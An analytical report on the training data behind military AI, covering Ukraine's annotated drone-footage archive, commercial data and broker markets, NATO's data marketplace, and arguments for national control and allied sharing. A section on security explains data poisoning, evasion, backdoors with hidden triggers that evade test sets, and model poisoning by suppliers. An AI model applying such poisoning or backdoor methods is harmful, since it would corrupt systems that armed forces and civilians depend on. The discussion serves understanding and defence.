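# Data markets, allied data sharing and the security of military AI

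## What military AI learns from and how its data can be corrupted

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks such as finding vehicles in drone video, transcribing intercepted calls or steering a drone over the last stretch to its target. Engineers build most of it by machine learning. They give a program many examples and adjust it until its answers fit them, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. Those examples are the training data, and armed forces often do not own them. An ally may hold the battlefield video, a company may sell the satellite images, and much text and imagery comes from the open web, where anyone can post.

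An army that relies on other people's data can lose access to it, and may also take in data that an enemy has planted. It still needs data, because machines have to be shown how to tell a road from an obstacle. People do this by intuition, but "machines cannot", Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in a report carried by the Indian news site ThePrint.

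### From the camera to the fielded model

Suppose engineers want a model that recognises armoured vehicles in video from a small drone. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) divides the work into four steps: engineers collect data, train a model on it, run the model on new inputs (called inference) and build it into a system that acts on the results. The most useful account of this work in wartime is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

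In 2022, a team of Ukrainian volunteers, which later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, gathered footage from fixed cameras along major roads because Russian equipment was moving along them. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, that traffic mostly stopped, and the footage and the models trained on it became much less useful. The team turned to drone video, where vehicles appear at many different angles, sizes and resolutions.

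Ownership of such a recording can be unclear. The unit that flew the drone has the video, but Kot, Burling Nebe and Taddeo (2025) point out in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* that the manufacturer may log flight data as ordinary business practice. They cite the British defence ministry's complaint that suppliers and other outsiders hold much of its data, which makes the data hard to reach or costly to update. In the United States, the government's rights over a product's technical data typically depend on who paid to develop the product.

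A raw frame is of little use to a recognition model until someone annotates it, for example by drawing a box around a tank and naming it. The Ukrainian ministry had too few staff for the job, so volunteers and private teams did much of it. Avengers gave them a common standard covering resolution, season and metadata (details of when, where and how a camera took the picture). The collection holds 5 million annotated frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Annotation companies can also become data holders. The American firm Enabled Intelligence has added more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage to a library that governments and companies use for training, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (2026).

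The next step is training. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn the pixels of a frame into scores for "tank", "truck" or "neither". For a frame x with label y, a model with parameters θ gives the answer f(x; θ), and a penalty L(f(x; θ), y) measures how wrong that answer is. Training searches for the θ that makes the average penalty over all the examples as small as possible. The drone carries θ into the field, but not the frames used in training.

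Few teams train a model from scratch. Most take a model that somebody else has trained on broad data and train it further on a smaller, specialised set, which is called fine-tuning. If the starting model is large and suited to many tasks, it is called a foundation model. Fine-tuning needs much less computing power than the initial training, which can require an enormous amount. Ukraine trained publicly available models on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Avengers also found that several small models, each made for one kind of footage, performed better than a single comprehensive one.

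By this point, ownership is split. An outside developer made the base model, the ministry controls the frames, and the drone manufacturer may own the fine-tuned model, subject to its licence. Some firms train their models without the ministry's data. For example, ZIR, a Ukrainian company whose add-on kit lets strike drones detect targets, trained its model on open-source data.

Before a model is flown, it has to be tested on frames it was not trained on, since it can do well on pictures it has already seen and badly on everything else. For a particular Russian tank, the Avengers test set includes images of it in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. Whoever holds the test set has considerable influence over what counts as a working model, and may not be the firm that built the model.

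In use, the model runs on a cheap chip aboard the drone or on a server that receives the video. It scores each frame, and the system alerts an operator or locks on when a score crosses a set threshold. The ministry reports that a detector trained on the Avengers frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not give a false alarm rate, so the 70% figure is hard to judge.

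### Operational, training and retrieved data

The frame a drone's camera is capturing now is operational data, and the labelled frames its model learned from months earlier are training data. A mistake in an operational frame affects one sighting, but a mistake in the training data can affect every drone that carries the model.

Retrieved data matter more for systems that work with text. Suppose an intelligence officer asks a language model which Russian brigades use the tank in the picture. The software looks up recent reports and gives them to the model along with the question, without changing the model's parameters. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a vocabulary for machine learning security published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that retrieval lets people change the information such a system uses without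 retraining it. Adding a report updates the system at once. A false report also takes effect at once, but deleting it removes it from later answers.

Operational data can be used to train AI if somebody keeps them. Ukraine's Delta system, a shared digital map of the battlefield, combines data from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, scouts and allies. Its builders wanted to help commanders see the front. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* recounts that once those sources were digital and networked, their output also became training data. Most of the 5 million Avengers frames come from Delta, and the ministry keeps adding more.

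Data collected in operations can quickly become training data. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples to train on, and then updates all the listening stations remotely. Anyone who can influence what the sensors pick up therefore has some indirect influence over what the next model learns.

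Kot and colleagues want armed forces to protect live data from operations differently from large, older collections. Live data can reveal where troops are now. The older collections are used for planning and developing models, and may be safer to share.

### Why data can be shared and still withheld

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others out. An artillery shell is both. Street lighting is neither, which makes it a public good. A subscription television channel is a club good because any number of people can watch at once, but only those who have paid can watch.

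Data are not rivalrous, meaning that a hundred firms can train on the same frame without degrading it. Kot and colleagues argue that battlefield data are not naturally excludable either, because anyone near the fighting can record a destroyed tank. States still restrict access because the data lose strategic value once an enemy has them too. Kot and colleagues call the result an "artificial club good" and conclude that defence organisations should manage the club by setting rules on who may join and what members may do.

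The argument about excludability fits raw footage better than the annotated data that engineers train on. An annotated archive is excludable because its holder can keep it on a guarded server, and a bystander who can film one tank cannot film and label 5 million frames to a common standard. The Ukrainian ministry calls a dataset of that scale and quality virtually impossible for private companies to build.

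The owner can even grant use without handing over a copy. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reported that Ukraine will let up to 12 British defence firms train models on its data inside a protected system that the data do not leave. Owners take such care because copying is irreversible. If a member leaves with a copy of the frames, the owner still has them all but can no longer decide who else sees them.

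### Poisoning, camouflage, theft and honest error

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples. For the drone model, this could mean frames in which tanks are labelled "truck". The attacker doesn't need access to the drone, because the false examples affect the model during training, when the search for the best θ runs over them. The aim may be to make the model worse in general or to change its answer in a few chosen cases.

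Camouflage works on a finished model. A crew that drapes a net over its tank changes the picture, x, but not θ. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack evasion. Once the crew removes the net, the model recognises the tank again, whereas a poisoned model stays wrong until somebody repairs or replaces it. Ukrainian engineers respond to new camouflage and decoys by retraining on fresh footage, which can turn evasion into poisoning. If drones film an inflatable tank and an annotator labels it as real, the enemy's decoy has entered the training data without anyone breaking into a server.

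Theft copies data or software without changing the original. A thief may take the frames, extract the software from a captured drone, or query a working model enough times to infer details of its parameters or training data. Ukrainian developers encrypt the software on their drones, which CSIS credits with slowing Russian attempts to build equivalents. This encryption protects the model's parameters, θ, from copying, but it doesn't address bad frames that were used in training.

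Training data can cause errors without any enemy interference. The US Air Force JAG Corps' *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data* warns that a model that learns from unrepresentative or inaccurate data will make mistakes. This happened with the Ukrainian roadside cameras. Nobody had tampered with the footage, but the war moved and the footage no longer matched it. Engineers call such a mismatch between training conditions and conditions of use distribution shift.

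Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leave out flaws of this sort because they study attacks, but someone investigating a failing model has to consider accidents as well as attacks. A tired volunteer who labels a tank as a truck produces the same record as a saboteur who does it on purpose, and both records affect training in the same way. The investigator cannot tell them apart from the image and label alone, and needs to know who labelled the image, what else that person labelled, and whether the mistakes form a pattern that would help an enemy.

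### Backdoors, triggers and provenance

If crude poisoning makes the drone model miss tanks everywhere, its makers will probably notice in testing and hold it back. An attacker can avoid this with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. For example, the model might recognise tanks correctly but report a truck when a tank has a certain mark painted on its hull.

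Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger must be rare in normal conditions, or users would soon become suspicious. This rarity also means that an ordinary test can miss the backdoor. The Avengers test set covers colours, bushes and nets, but a model with a backdoor could pass on all of them if no test frame showed the mark. For this kind of poisoning, an attacker needs access to the training data beforehand and must later be able to influence what the camera sees. An army can do the latter by painting the mark on its own tanks.

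A supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems, can plant a backdoor directly in a model instead of in its training footage. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. A drone manufacturer that fine-tunes a public model is therefore trusting people it may never have met, even if it guards its own footage carefully.

Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and who has changed it. For one frame of the drone dataset, the record would list the drone and unit that captured it, the date, the annotator, and every later edit. An engineer who finds one bad frame can then find everything else from the same source, instead of suspecting all 5 million. The record cannot prove that a label is right, however, and buyers may not get one this complete. Enabled Intelligence does not disclose exactly who supplies its video from the Ukrainian front, according to RBC-Ukraine.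 There may be good reasons for the secrecy, and approved users may know more, but outsiders cannot check the video's provenance.

### Four views on where the data should come from

Supporters of the commercial market argue that governments should buy data from companies, which already collect much of what armed forces need. Supporters of national control respond that a state should own and govern the data behind its weapons, because a supplier's interests can differ from the state's. Others want allies to pool their data, since no single country collects enough data on the conditions in which it may have to fight. The most cautious argue that military systems should be kept apart from open and commercial sources, because an enemy can use those sources to attack them.

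These views differ on facts as much as on principle. They differ on whether more data makes a military system better or only more of the right data does, and on whether data held by another country or company will still be available in a crisis. They also differ on how much of an open or shared dataset an enemy would have to alter to do harm, and on whether anyone could find and repair the damage.

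## The case for buying data on the commercial market

Supporters of buying data point out that a government satellite takes years to design and launch, while a company may already have one passing over the area an army cares about. Because data are not rivalrous, the company can sell the same picture to a mining firm and a defence ministry, and each pays only part of the satellite's cost.

*National Security Space* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, gives several examples. The US military's ground sensors for tracking objects in orbit do not fully cover some parts of the world, so the Space Force bought commercial telescope observations to improve its monitoring of the southern hemisphere. Commercial images are also unclassified, which makes them easier to share. In December 2024 a commercial report helped US Southern Command identify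 possible secret airstrips in Ecuador. The United States gave the report to the Ecuadorian government, which investigated and disabled the strips.

Buying data can also be quicker than asking another government office for it, since a company that wants to be paid has a reason to deliver. Jaim Coddington helped lead data operations at Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to drone video and other imagery. Writing in the defence technology publication C4ISRNET in 2021, Coddington called slow release of data by partner organisations the project's biggest obstacle. Some requests took months, even when senior leaders had made them, leaving engineers and annotators with little to do. Coddington recommended freer sharing inside government, not more purchases.

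Government paperwork can still slow a purchase. In 2024 Space Force lawyers questioned the prepaid credits that units used to buy data quickly, and the replacement procedure added a check on every price. Officials expected that buying an image report for an urgent request would take four to six weeks, though such a report should generally arrive within 72 hours. The government's purchasing agency then approved prices in advance for three kinds of report, and GAO found the delays appeared to have eased.

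Most of the purchases in the audit supply operational data, such as the current location of a satellite or ship. There is less evidence about buying data to train models. The same images could often serve both purposes, but the buyer needs a licence that allows both.

### Who sells data, and on what terms

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, also buys commercial satellite images for the rest of the defence department and the intelligence agencies. It uses three suppliers, Vantor, Planet Labs and BlackSky, under a contract worth up to $4 billion. One can photograph the same place repeatedly at short intervals, and another photographs the whole world every day. Buying these images frees government satellites for harder jobs.

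Other companies sell conclusions drawn from images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analyses imagery for the US government, has bought estimates of changes in countries' oil storage. It also tested a company's algorithm for detecting tree loss and used it to find new illicit airstrips. Buying conclusions saves analysts time, but the buyer may find it harder to check how the company reached them.

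Data brokers sell records about people. Many phone apps record the phone's location, and their makers or advertising partners pass the records to brokers, who combine and resell them. A record usually carries an advertising identifier instead of a name, but a phone that is at one house every night and one barracks every day is easy to connect to a person. Officials call such data commercially available information because anyone, including a government agency, can buy it. The technology site Motherboard reported in 2020 that US Special Operations Command had bought access to Locate X, a tool for searching phone locations.

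Some brokers sell only the right to search their data. A contract in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG 21 11 Records Part I* (2021) covers 17 user licences for a web service with social media data and analysis tools. An analyst can look things up with such a subscription, but engineers need bulk data to train a model.

Annotation companies sell labour, and increasingly software that does part of the labelling. In September 2025 the NGA gave Enabled Intelligence a seven-year labelling contract worth up to $708.3 million, according to Payload's *Enabled Intelligence Bags $708M NGA Contract*. Other US defence and intelligence agencies can also use the contract.

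The buyer seldom owns the data, whatever the product. According to GAO, the US defence department generally buys a licence, and the vendor can still license the same data to others. The price rises with the number of people, organisations or countries that may see the data. A cheap licence may cover only the office that bought it. Broader ones cover the whole US government, or the US government plus Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 2025 three agencies agreed to share the cost of observations of satellites in high orbit, and paid for rights that let other US agencies use the data for free.

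Licence terms can matter a great deal for AI. The *Data Products EULA* (2023) of L3Harris, a large American defence contractor, includes a defence-wide licence that lets the customer copy and modify a dataset for internal databases and make "derivative works" from it. The customer may distribute those works only to defence and intelligence users, and only for an agreed field of use. A customer who wants to train a model on the data would need to establish whether the model counts as a derivative work. If it does, the restrictions could apply to the model on every drone that carries it.

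Confusion over licences has already discouraged buyers. One Space Force official told GAO that training an AI agent on data from the service's online marketplace was risky because the data might become unavailable when the contract ended. The officials who run the purchases replied that the data stay in a government library and that an agency with rights to them keeps its access. The first official had not known about the monthly meeting where agencies discuss such questions.

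### NATO's Global Data Marketplace

The Space Force's marketplace is a website where companies offer data and government offices place orders. It opened in 2020, and 319 vendors had joined by July 2026. Bluestaq, the contractor that runs it, owns the software but not the data on sale. The Space Force spent $123.9 million there between January 2023 and September 2025. Its main buying office made 590 purchases in that time, averaging about $130,000, so a small company can sell one product without first winning a large contract. Satellogic, a satellite imaging company, promoted its entry into the marketplace by citing immediate payment and anonymous transactions.

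NATO has adopted the same system. NATO (2026) announced its own Global Data Marketplace with the US Space Force on 17 November 2026, at a conference in İzmir, Turkey. DSEI Gateway News' *NATO issues RFI on Space Data Marketplace* (2025) reported that on 8 August 2025 the alliance's communications agency, the NCIA, asked industry for ideas for such a marketplace. The NCIA wanted a platform that would serve both NATO's surveillance of the Earth from space and its tracking of objects in orbit.

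The marketplace that opened is narrower for now. *NATO Edge 2026* (Felstead, 2026) described a purchasing route mainly for data about activity in space, with 222 companies from 17 allied countries taking part. Purchased observations go into a NATO data library alongside those from member states. These data could help train a model to recognise an unusual satellite manoeuvre, but would be of little use for training a drone to find tanks.

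Felstead also reported that NATO keeps "data ownership and control" in the library. NATO probably does not own every observation it pays for, however, because the American marketplace uses the same technology and its customers generally buy licences. NATO may control the library and decide who can log in, while a vendor still owns the data and sells them elsewhere.

It is too early to judge whether the marketplace makes buying faster. NATO expected to make its first purchase before the end of 2026, for its space operations at Ramstein in Germany, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO launches marketplace for commercial space data* (2026). HawkEye 360, which locates radio transmitters from orbit, announced an order on the day the marketplace launched. It said Luxembourg's defence directorate had chosen the marketplace as the route for supplying radio-frequency data to NATO's space command.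 The company did not disclose the order's value, duration or delivery schedule, according to EconoTimes' *HawkEye 360 Secures NATO Space Intelligence Order Through New Marketplace* (2026).

### Combat footage from an undisclosed source

Enabled Intelligence also sells data that it has already labelled. In June 2026 it began offering half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage, in a library that also holds radar images and foreign-language audio. The labels cover airborne objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, expects the footage to be most useful to customers who want to train models for aircraft and drones without labelling it themselves.

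DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that Kant did not share the footage's sources or name the company's current defence customers. The seller may not have been the Ukrainian defence ministry, because other organisations hold large archives. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian nonprofit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours. An archive of this size can therefore exist outside the ministry, though this does not mean that OCHI supplied Enabled Intelligence.

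Kant was clearer about who may use the footage, limiting it to approved users working in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Kant also mentioned parcel delivery and commercial remote sensing as likely uses, so the users need not all be armed forces. A buyer should ask, in confidence if necessary, who recorded the video and who allowed its sale. If a Ukrainian unit or ministry later disputed the sale, customers might already have trained models on the footage.

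The size of the collection can also mislead, because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical and a label may describe a whole clip. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours comes to 54 billion frames, compared with 5 million in the Ukrainian ministry's annotated dataset. Kant's statement to DefenseScoop that the footage offers "every weather condition, every terrain type" is a sales pitch that overstates its range, since Ukraine has no jungle, for example.

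### Rivals can buy too

Commercial data are cheap partly because companies sell them to many customers, some of whom may be hostile. GAO warns that American space companies can sell to countries that may be adversaries. Sellers can refuse, and in February 2026 one restricted its images of the Middle East to protect US forces. An army that needs an advantage over its enemy may therefore have to pay for exclusive rights or collect the data itself.

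Rivals can also buy data about soldiers. For the 2023 report *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University tested how easy this was. They searched hundreds of brokers' websites for offers of data on service members and veterans, then approached brokers as customers, using one American web domain and another ending in .asia. Brokers sold them records on named service members for 12 to 32 cents a person. The data for sale included home addresses, health conditions, finances and religion. Some brokers checked who the buyers were, but one offered to skip the check if the team paid by wire transfer.

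At those prices, records on a thousand service members cost between $120 and $320. A foreign intelligence service could use them to look for service members in debt or to learn where a unit's families live.

The United States has since restricted such sales. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. Sensitive data under the law includes whether a person is a member of the armed forces. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the law.

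The Justice Department's bulk data rule has applied since 8 April 2025, and its main auditing duties since 6 October 2025. It adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list of countries. For precise location data, the rule generally applies once a sale covers more than 1,000 American devices. It sets no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government or military personnel. An American broker that sells to a buyer in any other foreign country must also forbid the buyer by contract to pass the data on to a listed country.

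That last requirement matters for the Duke team's test, because a buyer with an Asian web domain might be anywhere, but it does not stop a buyer who lies. The two measures also cover only personal data, so they do not prevent a rival from buying satellite pictures of a tank depot.

Supporters of buying data can fairly argue that brokers would still sell to rivals if Western armed forces stopped buying. The sensible response is to control the sellers. But government contracts help fund an industry whose products can endanger soldiers, and an agency that depends on brokers has less reason to want strict limits on them.

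### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

Since the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Carpenter v. United States*, American police have generally needed a warrant to obtain a person's past phone locations from the phone company. But an agency can buy similar records from a broker without asking a judge. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data. Its staff had received permission to search the locations of American phones five times in two and a half years.

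Defenders of these purchases argue that it would be odd to deny an intelligence agency data that an advertiser or a foreign spy can buy. Critics answer that the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, and that people who let a weather app see their location have not agreed to government surveillance. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

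AI makes the dispute more serious. Reading millions of purchased records used to take many analysts, which limited what an agency could do with them. A language model can now do much of that reading. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans.

The office that oversees the intelligence agencies published its first report on their data purchases in September 2026, with figures on purchases of sensitive data and some of the spending. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) urges Congress to require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement. Disclosure helps outsiders assess the purchases, but it does not require agencies to get a judge's approval before buying the data.

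This objection is much stronger against buying personal data than against buying most of what a vehicle detector needs. A government could require warrants for Americans' phone locations and still buy pictures of Chinese aircraft carriers. The distinction is harder to apply to foundation models, because developers may have trained them on personal data from the web before any agency buys access.

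### Who owns data after labelling

When an army sends its drone video to a company for annotation, the army owns the video, but the labels the company adds are new. In C4ISRNET, Coddington wrote that labelling companies working for the government sometimes tried to make the data proprietary at this point, to gain "a little more money and leverage". Coddington did not name the companies or say how often this happened. If a company succeeded, the army would have to keep paying it or label the video again.

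A contract can prevent this. The Defense Innovation Board's *Building a DoD Data Economy*, a 2024 study by a panel that advises the US defence secretary, proposed that Congress require clear terms on data rights in every vendor agreement. The department would own data generated by commercial technology that it had funded, and would secure contractual rights to data from commercial subscriptions. It would also have broad rights over later transformations of the data, which would presumably include labels. The board also wanted a shared catalogue so that the department and defence companies could see what data already existed.

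The Defense Innovation Board recognised that companies have reasons to resist making data available. Defence programmes rarely reward them for it, and opening up a system often means losing revenue. Vendors can also point out that labelling is expensive. A company that acquired and labelled footage at its own cost, as Enabled Intelligence may have done with the Ukrainian video, can reasonably own the result and charge for its use. A company's claim is much weaker when the government supplied the video and paid for the labels.

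A company that labels government video may also use it to improve its own labelling model. It could then sell the better model to other customers, even if the government received every label it paid for. A contract that covers only the video and labels would not address this, so the government also needs to settle whether the company may train on the data and what happens to the resulting model.

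## The case for national control of military data

Contracts can protect a government that buys data, but supporters of national control doubt that a state should leave its most valuable military data to the market. They argue that some data are scarce, because few armies have recorded a large modern war, and that these data make weapons better. If both claims are true, a state that has the data can preserve its advantage by withholding them from rivals, and can use access to bargain with allies.

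Supporters of national control usually cite Ukraine as their example. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, point out that even the United States is short of good military data. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy discards most of it and so cannot use it to train models. Most of the combat footage that the United States and Israel have comes from overhead surveillance and from operations against much weaker opponents, so it is a poor guide to a war between large armies that both fly many drones.

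Kyiv does not have a monopoly on footage from the front, however, since OCHI's archive and the library that Enabled Intelligence sells also contain some. The ministry's annotated frames are harder to replace. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, explained the benefit of the labels to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A company building an interceptor for Shahed attack drones has no use for pictures of tanks or trenches. It needs thousands of images of Shaheds from different angles, and the labels let it find them.

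Such data plausibly improve weapons, though how much depends on how closely the footage resembles the next war. The claims about bargaining and exclusion are easier to test, because Ukraine has now traded data access with several allies and Russia has its own data platform.

### How Ukraine came to trade access

Ukraine was sharing military data before it had settled how to do so. In June 2025 it agreed with Britain that datasets from the front would feed into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). That August Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told Reuters that the data were "priceless for any country" (*Ukraine sees 'priceless' digital battlefield data trove as key to West's support*, 2025). Fedorov also called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" for building "win-win relations", according to the Kyiv Independent's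 *Ukraine developing 'careful' policy on sharing 'priceless' wartime data, minister tells Reuters*, after President Trump had repeatedly said that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, held no cards.

Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026 and promised a system where allies could train their models, as Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. The government opened access on 12 March. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said that arms manufacturers would train models on a defence ministry platform without direct access to sensitive databases, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Each company would get data chosen for its task, and the government would keep control of the full collection.

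Fedorov gave a military reason for opening the data as well as a diplomatic one. He said in Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) that Ukraine would gain from faster development of models it could use against Russia. A partner can therefore offer a working model in return for access, even if it sends no extra money or arms.

### What Germany, Britain and Denmark offered

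Germany and Ukraine signed a memorandum on defence data exchange on 14 April 2026. In *Ukraine and Germany sign a memorandum on defence data exchange*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence called it the country's first agreement with partners on exchanging defence data, although the British deal of June 2025 had already promised front-line datasets. Ukraine would supply data from Delta and other digital systems for developing AI models and analytical tools. According to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, the two countries would also build a joint system to analyse how German weapons, including the PzH 2000 howitzer and the IRIS-T air defence system, perform in Ukrainian hands. German manufacturers can learn how their weapons hold up in a major war, and Ukrainian crews may get better weapons.

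Germany announced €4 billion in military support for Ukraine during the same consultations. Euronews (2026) reported that the package included several hundred Patriot missiles, 36 IRIS-T launchers, €300 million for long-range strike weapons and joint production of 5,000 AI-enabled strike drones. Germany was already a major supporter of Ukraine, and the two governments signed ten agreements that day, so the whole package should not be read as payment for the data.

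Britain followed on 24 August, when Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. The agreement made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform built around the ministry's annotated frames. In return, Ukraine could draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The government put no figure on this help. Earlier in the year, it had committed £500,000 to a team of AI experts to support Ukraine, RBC-Ukraine reported.

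The first pilot project mainly benefits Britain. It combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that will guard a British defence site against protesters and spies. Another project will explore low-power AI chips for drones and robots, which could be more useful to Ukraine.

Burnham had also announced that the missile maker MBDA could release classified information about British components of the SCALP cruise missile, so that Ukraine could set up assembly lines. The trade site DroneXL (2026) treats this as part of what was given in exchange for the data. The British government mentioned the two decisions together but did not say that one was made in exchange for the other.

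In September, the British defence ministry invited companies to propose uses for Ukraine's AI training platform. It was especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release of data to protect troops who are still fighting.

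The agreement with Denmark came in November. Denmark's Defence AI Centre may train models on the platform and use the results to develop defence systems, again without direct access to the frames, according to the Ukrainian ministry's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Danish companies and research institutions may join later. Ukraine benefits unusually directly from this agreement because the new models are meant for both countries' forces, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026). The Danish ministry did not say what the models would do or when they would be ready.

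These agreements show that allies want the data. They are weaker evidence that sharing data brings Ukraine support it would not otherwise have had, since all three countries were already helping it. The United States is the harder test of whether data brings support, and Steckler and Winter-Levy regard American support as Kyiv's immediate goal. A statement of intent signed in July covered exports of Ukrainian drones for American testing and possible joint production. DroneXL found no mention of the data archives in it and, as of late August, no separate American agreement on Avengers.

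### Why a renewed supply keeps its value

Ukraine's refusal to hand over the frames also protects its bargaining position. Once a partner has a copy, it can train on the data indefinitely, and the owner can no longer withdraw access. In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, the blogger guywj calls a fixed dataset like this a stock, as opposed to a flow, which is data that keep arriving because something in the world keeps producing them.

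Russian crews add cages and improvised armour to their tanks, and a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them. Suppose a detector finds 80 out of 100 Russian vehicles when it is new, but only 60 a year later because crews have changed their camouflage. If the partner owns a copy of the original frames, Ukraine cannot stop it from detecting those 60. To detect the other 20, the partner needs the new footage that the ministry keeps adding, which Ukraine can withhold.

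A continuous flow of data gives its owner little leverage if nobody controls access to it. Factory sensors constantly produce new data, but thousands of firms own the sensors, and no government office can set terms for access to all of it. In Ukraine, by contrast, a single centre in the defence ministry manages the datasets. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that this lets Kyiv update or withdraw a partner's permissions as the relationship changes.

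The owner's influence also depends on how a partner uses the data. Data used in the initial training of a large model shape its parameters, and the owner cannot then withdraw the data. Fine-tuning gives the owner more influence, since a developer needs fresh data for each new round. Retrieval gives the owner the most, because the software has to search the owner's database whenever somebody asks a question. Ukraine's arrangement is closest to fine-tuning. A partner has to return to Ukraine for new data when its detector goes out of date, but it can keep using the old detector in the meantime.

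Some data are renewed constantly but still give their owner little power. The blogger gives the example of records from Britain's National Health Service. An AI company might learn enough from one bulk training run to manage without updates for years. Drone footage ages faster, which makes Ukraine's case stronger but also ties the value of the supply to the war. If the fighting stopped, the archive would gradually become a stock, still useful for training but giving partners less reason to return.

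Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that Ukraine depends too heavily on its allies to credibly threaten to cut off their access to its data, and that doing so would probably hurt Ukraine more than it would hurt them. If Ukraine restricts access too much, partners may invest in alternatives, including synthetic data (artificial examples generated by computer). Their claim is therefore more modest than the word "leverage" suggests. They argue that regular access gives both sides a reason to keep working together. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to give the archive away, but data cannot replace the political will to support Ukraine.

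### Defence ministries as club managers

A state may want control of its data even if it never trades them. Kot and colleagues, who described battlefield data as an artificial club good, worry mainly about the companies that work for defence ministries. The researchers reviewed published data policies from NATO, several of its members, Australia and New Zealand. All the defence organisations recognised that battlefield data were valuable, but only Germany, Britain and the United States had policies for exerting some control over them, and only the American policies included plans to use them for developing AI.

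Even under the American approach, intellectual property problems often kept the department from accessing data from systems it had paid for. Germany's effort was narrower, requiring contractors on the Future Combat Air System, a planned European fighter aircraft, to supply operational data through a central platform. Britain requires contractors to share test data, including data from drone tests, but had not specified whether anyone could use this data to develop AI.

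Kot and colleagues warn that ministries could drift into "data feudalism", in which they depend on technology companies for data about their own wars. They cite Starlink's refusal to switch on its satellite internet service in support of a Ukrainian offensive. The case illustrates the danger of relying on a company that can refuse service during a war, although it concerned communications rather than data.

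Advocates of national control want ministries to manage the data themselves, partly because taxpayers fund the operations that generate the data and much of the equipment that records them. They also argue from just war theory, the body of thought on when and how states may fight, which requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep force in proportion. A ministry that fields AI weapons must therefore oversee them closely, and needs large amounts of realistic data to make them reliable.

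The argument about public money does not cover products that companies developed at their own expense. The ethical argument shows that a ministry needs access to good data for training and testing, but not that it must own all of that data, since a contract could secure the same access.

Ministries could admit government agencies, allies and vetted contractors to the club. They would set common formats, check quality, log who uses the data and punish misuse. A separate body would monitor whether collection respected human rights, and arbitrators would settle disputes over intellectual property. All relevant contractors would have equal access to the data and would have to test their AI systems on it before a ministry adopted them. This could help a small company with a good model but no data archive compete with an established supplier.

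Kot and colleagues prefer a data mesh to a single central database. In a data mesh, each part of an organisation stores and checks its own data but follows common rules and lists its holdings in a shared catalogue. People close to the source are more likely to notice mistakes, and a thief who breaks into one store does not get the rest. The design makes it harder to use data as leverage, which requires one office that can turn partners away. A ministry could combine the two by leaving the frames with the units that know them best and giving a central office the final decision on foreign access.

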